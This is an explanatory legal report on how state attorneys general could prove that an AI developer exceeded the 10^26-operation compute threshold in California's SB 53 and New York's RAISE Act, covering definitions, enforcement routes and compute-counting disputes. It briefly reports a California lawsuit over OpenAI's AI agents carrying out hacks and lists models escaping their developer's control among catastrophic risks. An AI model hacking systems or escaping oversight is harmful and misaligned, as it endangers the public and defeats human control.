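# How state attorneys general could prove a developer crossed a frontier AI compute threshold

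## Which developers do the two laws cover, and who decides?

California and New York have each enacted a law for the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish certain safety information and report serious incidents to the state. They apply only to developers of models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. No state agency measures that number, so each developer calculates it and acts on the result. The state attorneys general enforce the laws. If one suspects that a developer is above the threshold but treats itself as below it, this may be hard to prove because the developer holds the best records of the training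 run.

### What the threshold measures

An AI model of this kind is in essence a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. The developer's chips run a stretch of text through the model, compare the output with the text that really came next, adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this across trillions of words. Every step consists of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single piece of arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. (FLOP/s is a rate. It describes how fast a chip works, where FLOP describes how much work a training run took.)

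A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 116 days. A company with a large data centre could therefore cross the threshold within a few months, or stop just short of it. Both statutes count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by having its chips work in whole numbers.

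Legislators care about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. A developer can plan its compute before training and count it afterwards, but it can measure capability only once there is a model to test. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, for now prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based only on the developer's characteristics. It thinks a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk. It also expects any compute threshold to go out of date as training becomes more efficient, as developers distil large models into small ones, and as more computation moves from training to answering questions. A developer can therefore have a very capable model and still be below the threshold, so a model's performance alone does not prove that its developer crossed it.

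The figure had already caused argument in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to produce. Critics feared that a fixed line would catch routine development and miss smaller models with worrying abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed with its goals but objected that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. He then set up an expert working group, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with "trust but verify" as its guiding principle. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

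SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and replaced the training-cost test with a company revenue test. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the pairing was meant to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies, and noted that outside analysts then put only a few models above the compute threshold. An outsider can check revenue much more easily than compute, because revenue appears in a company's accounts and no routine business filing shows how many operations went into a model.

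### Who falls inside the definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Such a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

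Under this wording, the law can cover a developer in the middle of a training run, based on the computing power it intends to use, and a single model is enough. The revenue test resets each January and includes parent and sister companies, so a small laboratory owned by a high-revenue company can count as large. The model's abilities, number of users and safety record don't affect whether a developer is covered.

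The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats nearly word for word the California definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Unlike SB 53, it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which may matter if several companies share one training run.

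Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

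| Duty | Who owes it | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Alert an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
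| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
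| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No such duty | Yes |

The heavier duties, and the civil penalties that either attorney general can seek, apply to large frontier developers. For most purposes, a state would therefore need to prove that a developer crossed both the compute and revenue thresholds.

None of these documents has to state how much compute a model took, so a company can comply fully without ever publishing the number that brings it under the law. The basic transparency report covers the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A developer may put this information in a model card, the fact sheet that many companies already publish with a release. Large frontier developers add summaries of their risk assessments.

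Older accounts of the New York law can give the wrong test for which developers it covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, which repealed the earlier article and added a new one. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), counts the present compute and revenue thresholds among the changes. Many older accounts are still in circulation, including *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), in which CCIA, a technology trade association, described the bill before Hochul had acted on it. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), runs from section 1420 to section 1429 and includes the 2027 effective date.

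### Each developer classifies itself

Neither statute provides a procedure for asking the state whether the law applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final RAISE Act, recommends that companies carry out an "applicability assessment" to check whether their training exceeds, or is intended to exceed, 10^26 operations and whether their revenue passes $500 million. A company that concludes it is not covered need do nothing more. Neither statute requires it to file a notice of exemption, publish an estimate, or give the state its reasons. No outside auditor has to check its conclusion either, because California and New York do not require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts them with the newer Illinois law on this point.

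If a developer told the state in writing that it had used 9 × 10^25 operations, an investigator could test that claim. The state is more likely to find that the company has no framework on its website and has filed no quarterly summary. This may be innocent: the company may be under the compute threshold, it may be over the threshold but earn less than $500 million and so owe only the lighter duties, or it may have trained a model too specialised to be a foundation model. From outside, these cases look the same as a miscount or deliberate evasion.

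Classification can also depend on a point of law, so two careful lawyers could in good faith classify the same company differently even if they agree on the arithmetic. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York Act as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models. A company that takes someone else's large model and trains it a little further is harder to classify. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, says Airbnb, which relies on the open model Qwen, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service if the original developer's compute counts towards the total.

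SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how easily a person can tell in advance that the law will apply, and it must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays in place until the legislature changes it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, still listed which companies to cover among the design decisions facing the state in November 2026.

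### The New York filing list

Unlike California, New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state (RAISE Act, section 1428). The statement gives the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. It does not have to include training compute unless the office that receives it adds that to the form. That office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed.

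The list will record how companies classify themselves. A company that files has accepted that it is a large frontier developer, and because the two states share their definitions, it would have trouble denying this in California. A company that stays off the list has in effect taken the opposite view, but what an investigator can infer from this depends on the company. A start-up with modest sales may be absent only because its revenue is too low. If a company has revenue well over $500 million and sells a general-purpose model in New York, there are few lawful reasons for its absence, and the main one is that it puts its training compute at or below 10^26. Its absence therefore suggests what the company believes about its compute, or wants others to believe, but is not evidence of the true figure.

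Large frontier developers pay for the New York office in pro rata shares, so each company that stays off the list leaves the rest with a larger bill. That may give the others a reason to read the list closely, though it is uncertain whether any would complain to the state. The filing duty begins only when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 there is no list to consult.

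### Who enforces the laws

California divides the work between two bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, receives incident reports, including those from the public, and the summaries on internal use of models. The Attorney General receives reports from employees with safety responsibilities and is the only one who can sue for the civil penalty. SB 53 gives neither body an express power to rule that a particular developer is above the threshold, so the question would be decided in a lawsuit.

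New York also has its Attorney General bring the lawsuit, but it gives a regulator a role in enforcement too. A new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the Act. Davis Polk, another law firm, described the office as still unnamed. The office can make rules to implement the Act and can consider further reporting requirements. It must also consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure statement is missing. The hearing would have to settle whether the company owed a statement at all, so DFS, rather than a court, could make the first official finding on a developer's status in New York. At the hearing, a company may also be able to dispute the meaning of "large frontier model", a term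 that the fining clause uses but the Act never defines.

No public dispute has yet been about whether a developer crossed the threshold, and the closest cases concern a developer's conduct. In February 2026 Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of hacks by its AI agents. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint also alleges OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information,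 blog posts and redacted messages. If true, this suggests that an attorney general who wanted a developer's training records might have to fight for them.

### Whether federal law has displaced either statute

As of early December 2026, both statutes stand, and Congress has passed no law that overrides them. A bipartisan House draft in June would have stopped states for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft described in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally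 burdensome national standard", but it does not repeal or suspend any of them. In April, Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets, while in August the consultancy KPMG (2026) wrote only that some state laws may face a challenge. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over a Colorado law, but no ruling against SB 53 or the RAISE Act has come to light. After the November midterm elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue and thought a federal standard was possible. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a developer disputing the threshold could raise pre-emption as a separate defence.

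## What would an attorney general have to prove?

To recover a civil penalty under either law, an attorney general would have to prove each of the following, by the usual civil standard that a fact is more likely true than not:

1. The model is a foundation model.
2. Its training took more than 10^26 operations or, if the run is still in progress, the developer intends to use that many.
3. The defendant is the person that trained the model or began training it.
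4. The defendant and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.
5. The defendant breached a duty that carries a penalty.
6. In New York only, someone developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in the state.

A defendant has to defeat only one of these elements. A company that considers itself below the threshold will presumably focus on disputing the compute element, but it can also dispute the others.

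### The model, its developer and the link to the state

For a general chatbot, the developer's own advertising and technical documentation will usually show that the model is general enough to qualify as a foundation model. A company that trained a model only to forecast the weather has a real defence that its model is too specialized, however many operations the training took. Coding models are less clear. An investigator would want to know whether the developer started from a general-purpose model, because that earlier model might meet the definition even if the finished product does not.

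It may also be unclear who trained the model. Suppose a parent company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and its subsidiary spends another 5 × 10^25 on improving it. The total is above the threshold, but neither company crossed it alone. Both laws count affiliates' revenue together, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used. New York could argue that the two companies acted in concert and so count as one person. SB 53 does not define a person that way, so California would have to argue that the subsidiary takes on the compute of the model it started from, or that the two companies were really one developer. If the base model came from an unrelated company, the state may also need that company's compute figure, which may not be public. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen (Curl, 2025,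 *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*).

The link to New York should be easy to prove for any model on general sale. The RAISE Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so one customer in the state is probably enough. For a model used only inside the company, the state would need evidence that the company developed or ran it using staff, offices or computers in New York. California's SB 53 contains no territorial limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two statutes, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* (2026), suggests that it may therefore apply to developers outside California. An out-of-state developer could still argue that the US Constitution limits California's power to regulate it.

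### Revenue above $500 million

An attorney general can normally prove a listed company's revenue from its published accounts. The laws use the calendar year, so if a company near the revenue threshold has a financial year that ends in June, an investigator would have to add up the four quarters that make up the calendar year. For a private company, the state would probably need audited accounts or tax returns, which it could demand with an investigative subpoena.

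Press reports are a poor substitute because AI start-ups often announce annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A start-up whose monthly revenue rose steadily from $10 million in January to $50 million in December could truthfully announce annualised revenue of $600 million, although it took in only $360 million that year.

It is harder to prove which companies count as affiliates. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, advises companies to check their consolidated revenue, the combined figure for a parent and its subsidiaries. The statutory definition is wider because it includes any company under common control with the developer. It can therefore cover two businesses owned by the same person, even if they have never published joint accounts. Neither law defines control. If a start-up has $100 million in revenue and a very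 large technology company owns 30 percent of it, the case could depend on whether that investor controls the start-up. The state would have to examine voting rights, board seats and contracts.

Revenue from any source counts, so a retailer or a bank that trained a large enough model would meet the revenue test through its ordinary sales. Curl proposed limiting the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business, but the legislature has not made that change.

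### The breach and the penalty

Section 22757.15 of SB 53 and section 1427 of the RAISE Act allow penalties for the same four failures: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Both sections apply these penalties only to large frontier developers. A company that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has duties, such as publishing what a California State Assembly committee analysis calls a "high-level transparency report". If it ignores them, neither attorney general can seek these penalties. Davis Polk notes that New York's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but that the law provides no way to enforce it against the smaller ones.

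California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version of the Act, as Morrison Foerster points out. In both states the amount depends on how severe the violation is. Neither statute specifies how to count violations when a document is missing. If a company had no framework and released four models without transparency reports, a court might count five violations, for maximum penalties of $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. It could instead count each month without a framework as a new violation, or the whole episode as one. The $5 million California penalty would be at most 1 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

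A missing framework is the simplest breach to prove, since an investigator only has to look at the company's website. An ordinary model card often contains the basic information required in a transparency report, so a developer may have met that part of the requirement by accident. The state would then have to rely on the missing summaries of risk assessments. The quarterly filing is a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment can argue that it had nothing to send. If the company never wrote a framework, the state cannot also prove that it failed to follow one.

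### Runs in progress

The state doesn't have to wait for a training run to finish, because the definition of a frontier developer also covers a person who "intends to use" enough compute. A developer whose chips have performed 3 × 10^25 operations of a planned 2 × 10^26 is already a frontier developer. Training must have begun, so a plan alone is not enough. The intent requirement concerns only the amount of compute, so the state need not prove that the developer meant to cross a legal threshold or had even heard of the law.

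Planning documents are direct evidence of how much compute a developer intended to use. A training plan usually gives the size of the model and the amount of text it will process, from which an expert can calculate the intended compute. Chip reservations, board budgets and investor presentations can support the calculation. Developers write most of these documents before the run starts, when they may have little reason to understate its size and may even overstate it to investors.

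The developer would have several replies. It could argue that an unfinished model might not be a frontier model, because both statutes define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. That reading would give the words "intends to use" almost no effect, a result courts try to avoid. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally. California would probably win this argument, though no court has considered it.

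A conditional plan is a better defence. A developer might approve a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and decide whether to continue to 2 × 10^26 only after seeing the results. Neither statute addresses this situation. An attorney general would look for signs that the decision was a formality, such as a contract that already committed the company to paying for the longer run.

A developer might also intend to cross the threshold but stop before reaching it. According to Nelson Mullins, a company that once qualifies as a frontier developer for a model keeps its obligations for that model even if its later compute use falls below the threshold. The statute contains no such rule, and the developer could argue from the present tense of "intends" that its duties ended when it gave up the plan. The state could still seek a penalty for the period before that.

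### Why the date of crossing matters

The state has to prove both that a developer crossed the threshold and when, because the duties begin at different moments. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 sells its models in both states. On 1 February 2027 it starts a training run. In June it releases the model, which has taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train. It then uses reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, and the total passes 10^26 operations on 1 September. In October it releases the improved version.

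If the extra training was an afterthought, the company became a large frontier developer on 1 September. From then on it needed a framework and, in New York, a disclosure statement. It needed a transparency report for the October release but not for the June release. If something went badly wrong with the first version in July, the company probably had no duty to report it, because that duty applies only to incidents involving frontier models.

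If internal emails show that the company planned the extra training from the start, it was a large frontier developer on 1 February and then went seven more months without a framework. At $1,000 a day, those 212 days without a disclosure statement would add $212,000 to a DFS fine. The June release probably still needed no transparency report, because the version customers received had not yet passed the threshold.

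Neither law gives a newly covered developer a grace period to write its framework. However, a company whose sales first pass $500 million during 2026 does not count as a large developer until 1 January 2027. The words "has trained" have no starting date, so a model finished in 2024 can make its developer a frontier developer today. But a release before 2026 cannot have breached SB 53, and a release before 2027 cannot have breached the RAISE Act.

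### Is a false claim to be below the threshold itself a violation?

Knowingly misstating a model's training compute usually does not violate these two laws' bans on false statements. The bans cover statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it and, for large frontier developers, whether they follow their own frameworks. They do not cover a

 claim such as "We trained this model with 9 × 10^25 operations."

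The state would have a better argument if the company tied its compute figure to safety, for example by announcing that its model is too small to pose a catastrophic risk and therefore needs no risk framework. That is a statement about risk, and a false compute figure could make it misleading. The company would reply that its statement may still be true, because both laws define catastrophic risk by possible deaths and damage, not by the size of the training run, and a model above the threshold may carry little risk.

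Even then, there is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest guess that nobody checked might not count as reasonable, while a written calculation by engineers, reviewed by a lawyer, probably would, even if it turned out to be wrong. Uncertainty about which operations count would help a developer claim this exception. OpenAI responded similarly to the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, attributing the disagreement to ambiguous language in its own framework, as Nolan reported.

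These bans also do little to avoid the main difficulty. They bind only frontier developers, so the state would have to prove the true compute before it could penalise a false statement, and a company that says nothing about its compute has made no statement to penalise. In New York, DFS can fine a company that submits false information in its disclosure statement. If the new office adds training compute to the form, a false figure would be a violation in its own right, but only companies that accept they are large frontier developers will fill in the form.

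### Other routes in California

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave existing legal remedies in place. This is useful to an attorney general because the penalty sections of both laws provide only for monetary penalties and don't authorise a court to order a developer to publish a framework, which may be what the state most wants.

California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General can ask for an injunction and for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for misleading 400 customers would be $1 million.

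The word "unlawful" in California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state base its claim on a breach of another statute. The California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a complaint about computer code for 3D-printed guns, alleges violations of specific firearms provisions in the Civil Code together with a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. A similar complaint could rest on a breach of SB 53. The state would still need to prove that the developer passed the compute threshold, because otherwise SB 53 imposed no duty. But it might not need to prove revenue above $500 million, because a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report has broken the law even though SB 53 sets no penalty for developers of that size.

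The developer would object that the legislature deliberately spared smaller companies and that the Attorney General cannot use a general law to undo that choice. The state could cite section 5(c) of SB 53, under which the Act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and add that the legislature exempted smaller developers from the penalty but not the duty. The state's argument seems stronger but is untested.

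To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that a public statement was likely to mislead people. Suppose a company advertises that it has calculated its training compute and is below the threshold, when nobody made the calculation. The state could prove that statement false without knowing the true number. A published figure of 5 × 10^25 operations would also be false if the company's own records showed 9 × 10^25, even though both numbers are below the threshold. But few customers choose a chatbot by how many operations went into training it, so the company would argue that the error misled no one about anything they cared about. Business customers who have to assess their suppliers' legal risk would make better witnesses.

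The state can also sue over what the developer did, without proving how much compute it used. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. When the state sued two months later, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. A claim that a company misled the public about its safeguards requires no compute figure, but it would be of little use against a developer that failed to publish a framework but caused no harm and said nothing misleading.

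### Other routes in New York

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the Attorney General to sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A court can order the business to stop and to pay restitution and damages. The state could base the illegality on a breach of the RAISE Act, much as California could with its own statute. It would need the compute figure, though perhaps not the revenue figure. The section treats the continuation of an illegal act as persistent, so a framework that has been missing for months would probably qualify, even if one missing document might not look like repeated illegality.

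Fraud under section 63(12) includes misrepresentation and concealment, and New York courts do not require proof that the business meant to deceive. The state could therefore sue over a false public statement about compute, and could win by showing that the company had no basis for its figure. But restitution may be hard to obtain, since the state would have to identify people who lost money because of the statement.

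DFS offers a third route, which the Attorney General does not control. The department's new office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, or $365,000 over a full year, and can also collect the company's unpaid share of the regulator's costs. At the required hearing, the office would have to find that the company passed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so this route requires proof of the compute figure just as a penalty lawsuit does. The undefined term "large frontier model" in the fining clause is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the clause covers only statements "required by this section", and the section requires them only from large frontier developers.

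The state has an advantage if DFS, rather than a court, decides the facts. In a penalty lawsuit, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the compute estimate is right. If DFS had already made that finding after a hearing, a New York court reviewing it would normally ask only whether substantial evidence supports it. The Attorney General could then try to rely on the finding in a lawsuit for the larger penalties, since New York courts sometimes treat an agency's decision as binding if the company had a full chance to contest it. The RAISE Act allows the daily fine in addition to any other penalty.

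## Which operations count, and how is the total calculated?

A DFS hearing, a penalty lawsuit and most of the other routes depend on the number of operations that went into one model. Calculating it requires deciding which of the developer's computations count, then estimating how many operations they took. The two laws give one sentence of guidance on which computations count and none on how to estimate the operations.

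### The counting rule

Under the California Legislature's text, the total "shall include computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning", as well as "reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, often to make a general model better at one kind of task. The New York State Senate copied California's rule almost word for word.

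The sentence settles whether fine-tuning counts, which federal Executive Order 14110 left unclear. That order, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it with heavy fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute, because they saw a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent at roughly that level. The state laws set no such minimum. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, also reads the total as cumulative in its explainer *California’s SB 53*.

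California courts usually read the word "include" as introducing examples, not a complete list, so the Attorney General could argue that other computing also belongs in the total. The developer would answer that a frontier model is one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so an operation counts only if it helped to train that particular model.

Running the finished model for customers is not training on either view. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK thresholds do not cover this computation, although a model can often do better on hard problems if it uses more computation on each answer. A company can therefore improve its product a good deal without adding to the total.

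### How other rules fill the gaps

Lawyers on both sides will probably turn to three sources on how to count compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it toward the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security included a counting rule for 10^26 operations in an export regulation it published in January 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes standards that would be hard for developers to game.

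| Computing in dispute | European Commission | Bureau of Industry and Security | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory runs and discarded versions | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them | Not addressed | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including samples the developer threw away | Count if more than 10% of training operations use one model's output | Count |
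| Training a larger "teacher" model | Leave out | Count under the same 10% test if the teacher's weights are unpublished | Count, unless the teacher is openly available |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Apparently leave out | Count |
| Training behind weights taken from an existing model | Count | Separate test for models built on published ones | Leave out if the model is openly available |

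None of these binds a court in California or New York. The EU guidance is the most detailed, but it interprets a different law. A recital to the AI Act expressly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and neither state's counting rule contains anything similar. The proposals from Casper and colleagues describe what a good standard would contain, so they are little evidence of what these legislatures meant.

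### Failed runs, experiments and branches

Suppose a training run fails after 3 × 10^25 operations. The engineers delete the weights, start over, and finish a model with another 9 × 10^25. The developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but it has the better argument that the failed run should not count, because nothing from that run went into the final model.

The state is in a stronger position if the engineers resumed training from a copy of the weights saved two days earlier. The two discarded days contributed nothing to the final model either, but the statute counts computing "for the original training run", with no exception for parts of a run that turned out to be useless, and most engineers would describe all of it as one run.

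Before a large run, developers usually train many small models to choose settings, then discard them. These experiments are more like the deleted first attempt, and the European Commission doesn't count them because they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. Casper and colleagues would count computing upstream of the final system, though they accept that it is unclear whether a company's basic research should count. An attorney general would do well to leave experiments out of the estimate unless the developer kept an experimental model's weights and built on them.

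The threshold also applies to each model separately. A company might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model, then 1.5 × 10^25 on a chat version and 1 × 10^25 on a coding version. Neither version passes the threshold, even with the base model's compute included. If the company then averages the two versions' weights to make a third model, its total includes the base model's compute once plus the compute spent on each version, or 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The European Commission expressly counts the training behind merged weights. A state could reach the same result by treating merging the weights as a material modification.

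### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The developer's best argument is that producing this text is preparation for training and should not count toward the total, just as the computing used by people paid to write examples would not count. The Bureau of Industry and Security supports this reading by excluding data collection and curation generally, but it makes an exception for heavy use of a single model's unpublished output. To have the computing counted, the state would stress the word "include" and SB 53's instruction to construe the law liberally.

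Generating training data can take more operations than training on it. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it with a model of the same size, because writing doesn't involve adjusting the model's weights. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the operations used to generate all 100 count toward the total. If the model generating the samples is the same size as the model being trained, and the samples are equally long, generating the data takes more than three times as many operations as training on it.

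Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with much less training. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model partly distilled from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute that went into R1. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in ways like this.

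New York's legislative history favours the developer. In the New York State Senate's text, the first version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 rewrite dropped that clause, so a developer can argue that the legislature considered covering distilled models and decided against it. The state could reply that the legislature was replacing the whole article to match California's law, and that the old clause never addressed whether to add the teacher's compute to the student's. That is possible, but a court would probably find the deletion more persuasive. The EU may have made a similar change. Casper and colleagues say the Commission's draft counted teacher models, and the final guidelines leave their training out.

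A company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, even if no customer ever uses the model. This narrows the loophole that worries Curl, in which a developer trains a large teacher and releases only the student. With enough revenue, the company must also have a framework, though it could perhaps release the student without a transparency report. The loophole is wider if the teacher belongs to someone else, or if the teacher took 8 × 10^25 operations and the student 4 × 10^25, so that only their sum exceeds 10^26.

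### Does a company inherit another developer's compute?

A retailer with $2 billion in revenue might download an open model and fine-tune it to answer customers' questions. If the original developer used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the retailer adds 10^22, the retailer increases the total by less than 0.01%.

The state would argue that the retailer now has a frontier model. The total must include the original training run, and the statute refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company made it. Curl thinks the statute seems to support counting the base model's compute.

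The retailer would point to the definition of a frontier developer, which covers a person who trains a frontier model only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The retailer used only 10^22 operations. On this reading, the counting rule determines whether the model is a frontier model, and the developer definition separately determines who is responsible for it. The state could reply that the developer definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run, so all the operations previously used to train a model count toward the total of anyone who builds on it.

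The retailer's reading seems better. The state's reading gives almost no effect to the words "the person has used", and it would treat a company that makes a trivial adjustment to a model as if it had trained the model from scratch. But the retailer's reading leaves a gap. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 9 × 10^25, the resulting model is well above the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer.

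Other rules avoid this choice by setting a separate threshold for later developers. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted models built on published ones unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The European Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights and uses a separate compute test to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no separate threshold for later developers.

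Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute behind free, openly available models, partly because records of how they were made are often poor. They warn that a developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model, downloading it again and claiming to have started from an open resource. To prevent this, they suggest counting the compute behind any model the same developer released within about the previous six months. The trick should fail under the state laws anyway, because the developer itself "used" the compute both before and after publishing the model.

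### Estimating compute from the model

Once the parties know what to count, there are two common ways to estimate the number of operations. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. "Parameters" is another word for weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule shows where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations per parameter. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter and how much of the error to pass to the previous layer. This takes about twice as much work, or 4 operations per parameter. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token.

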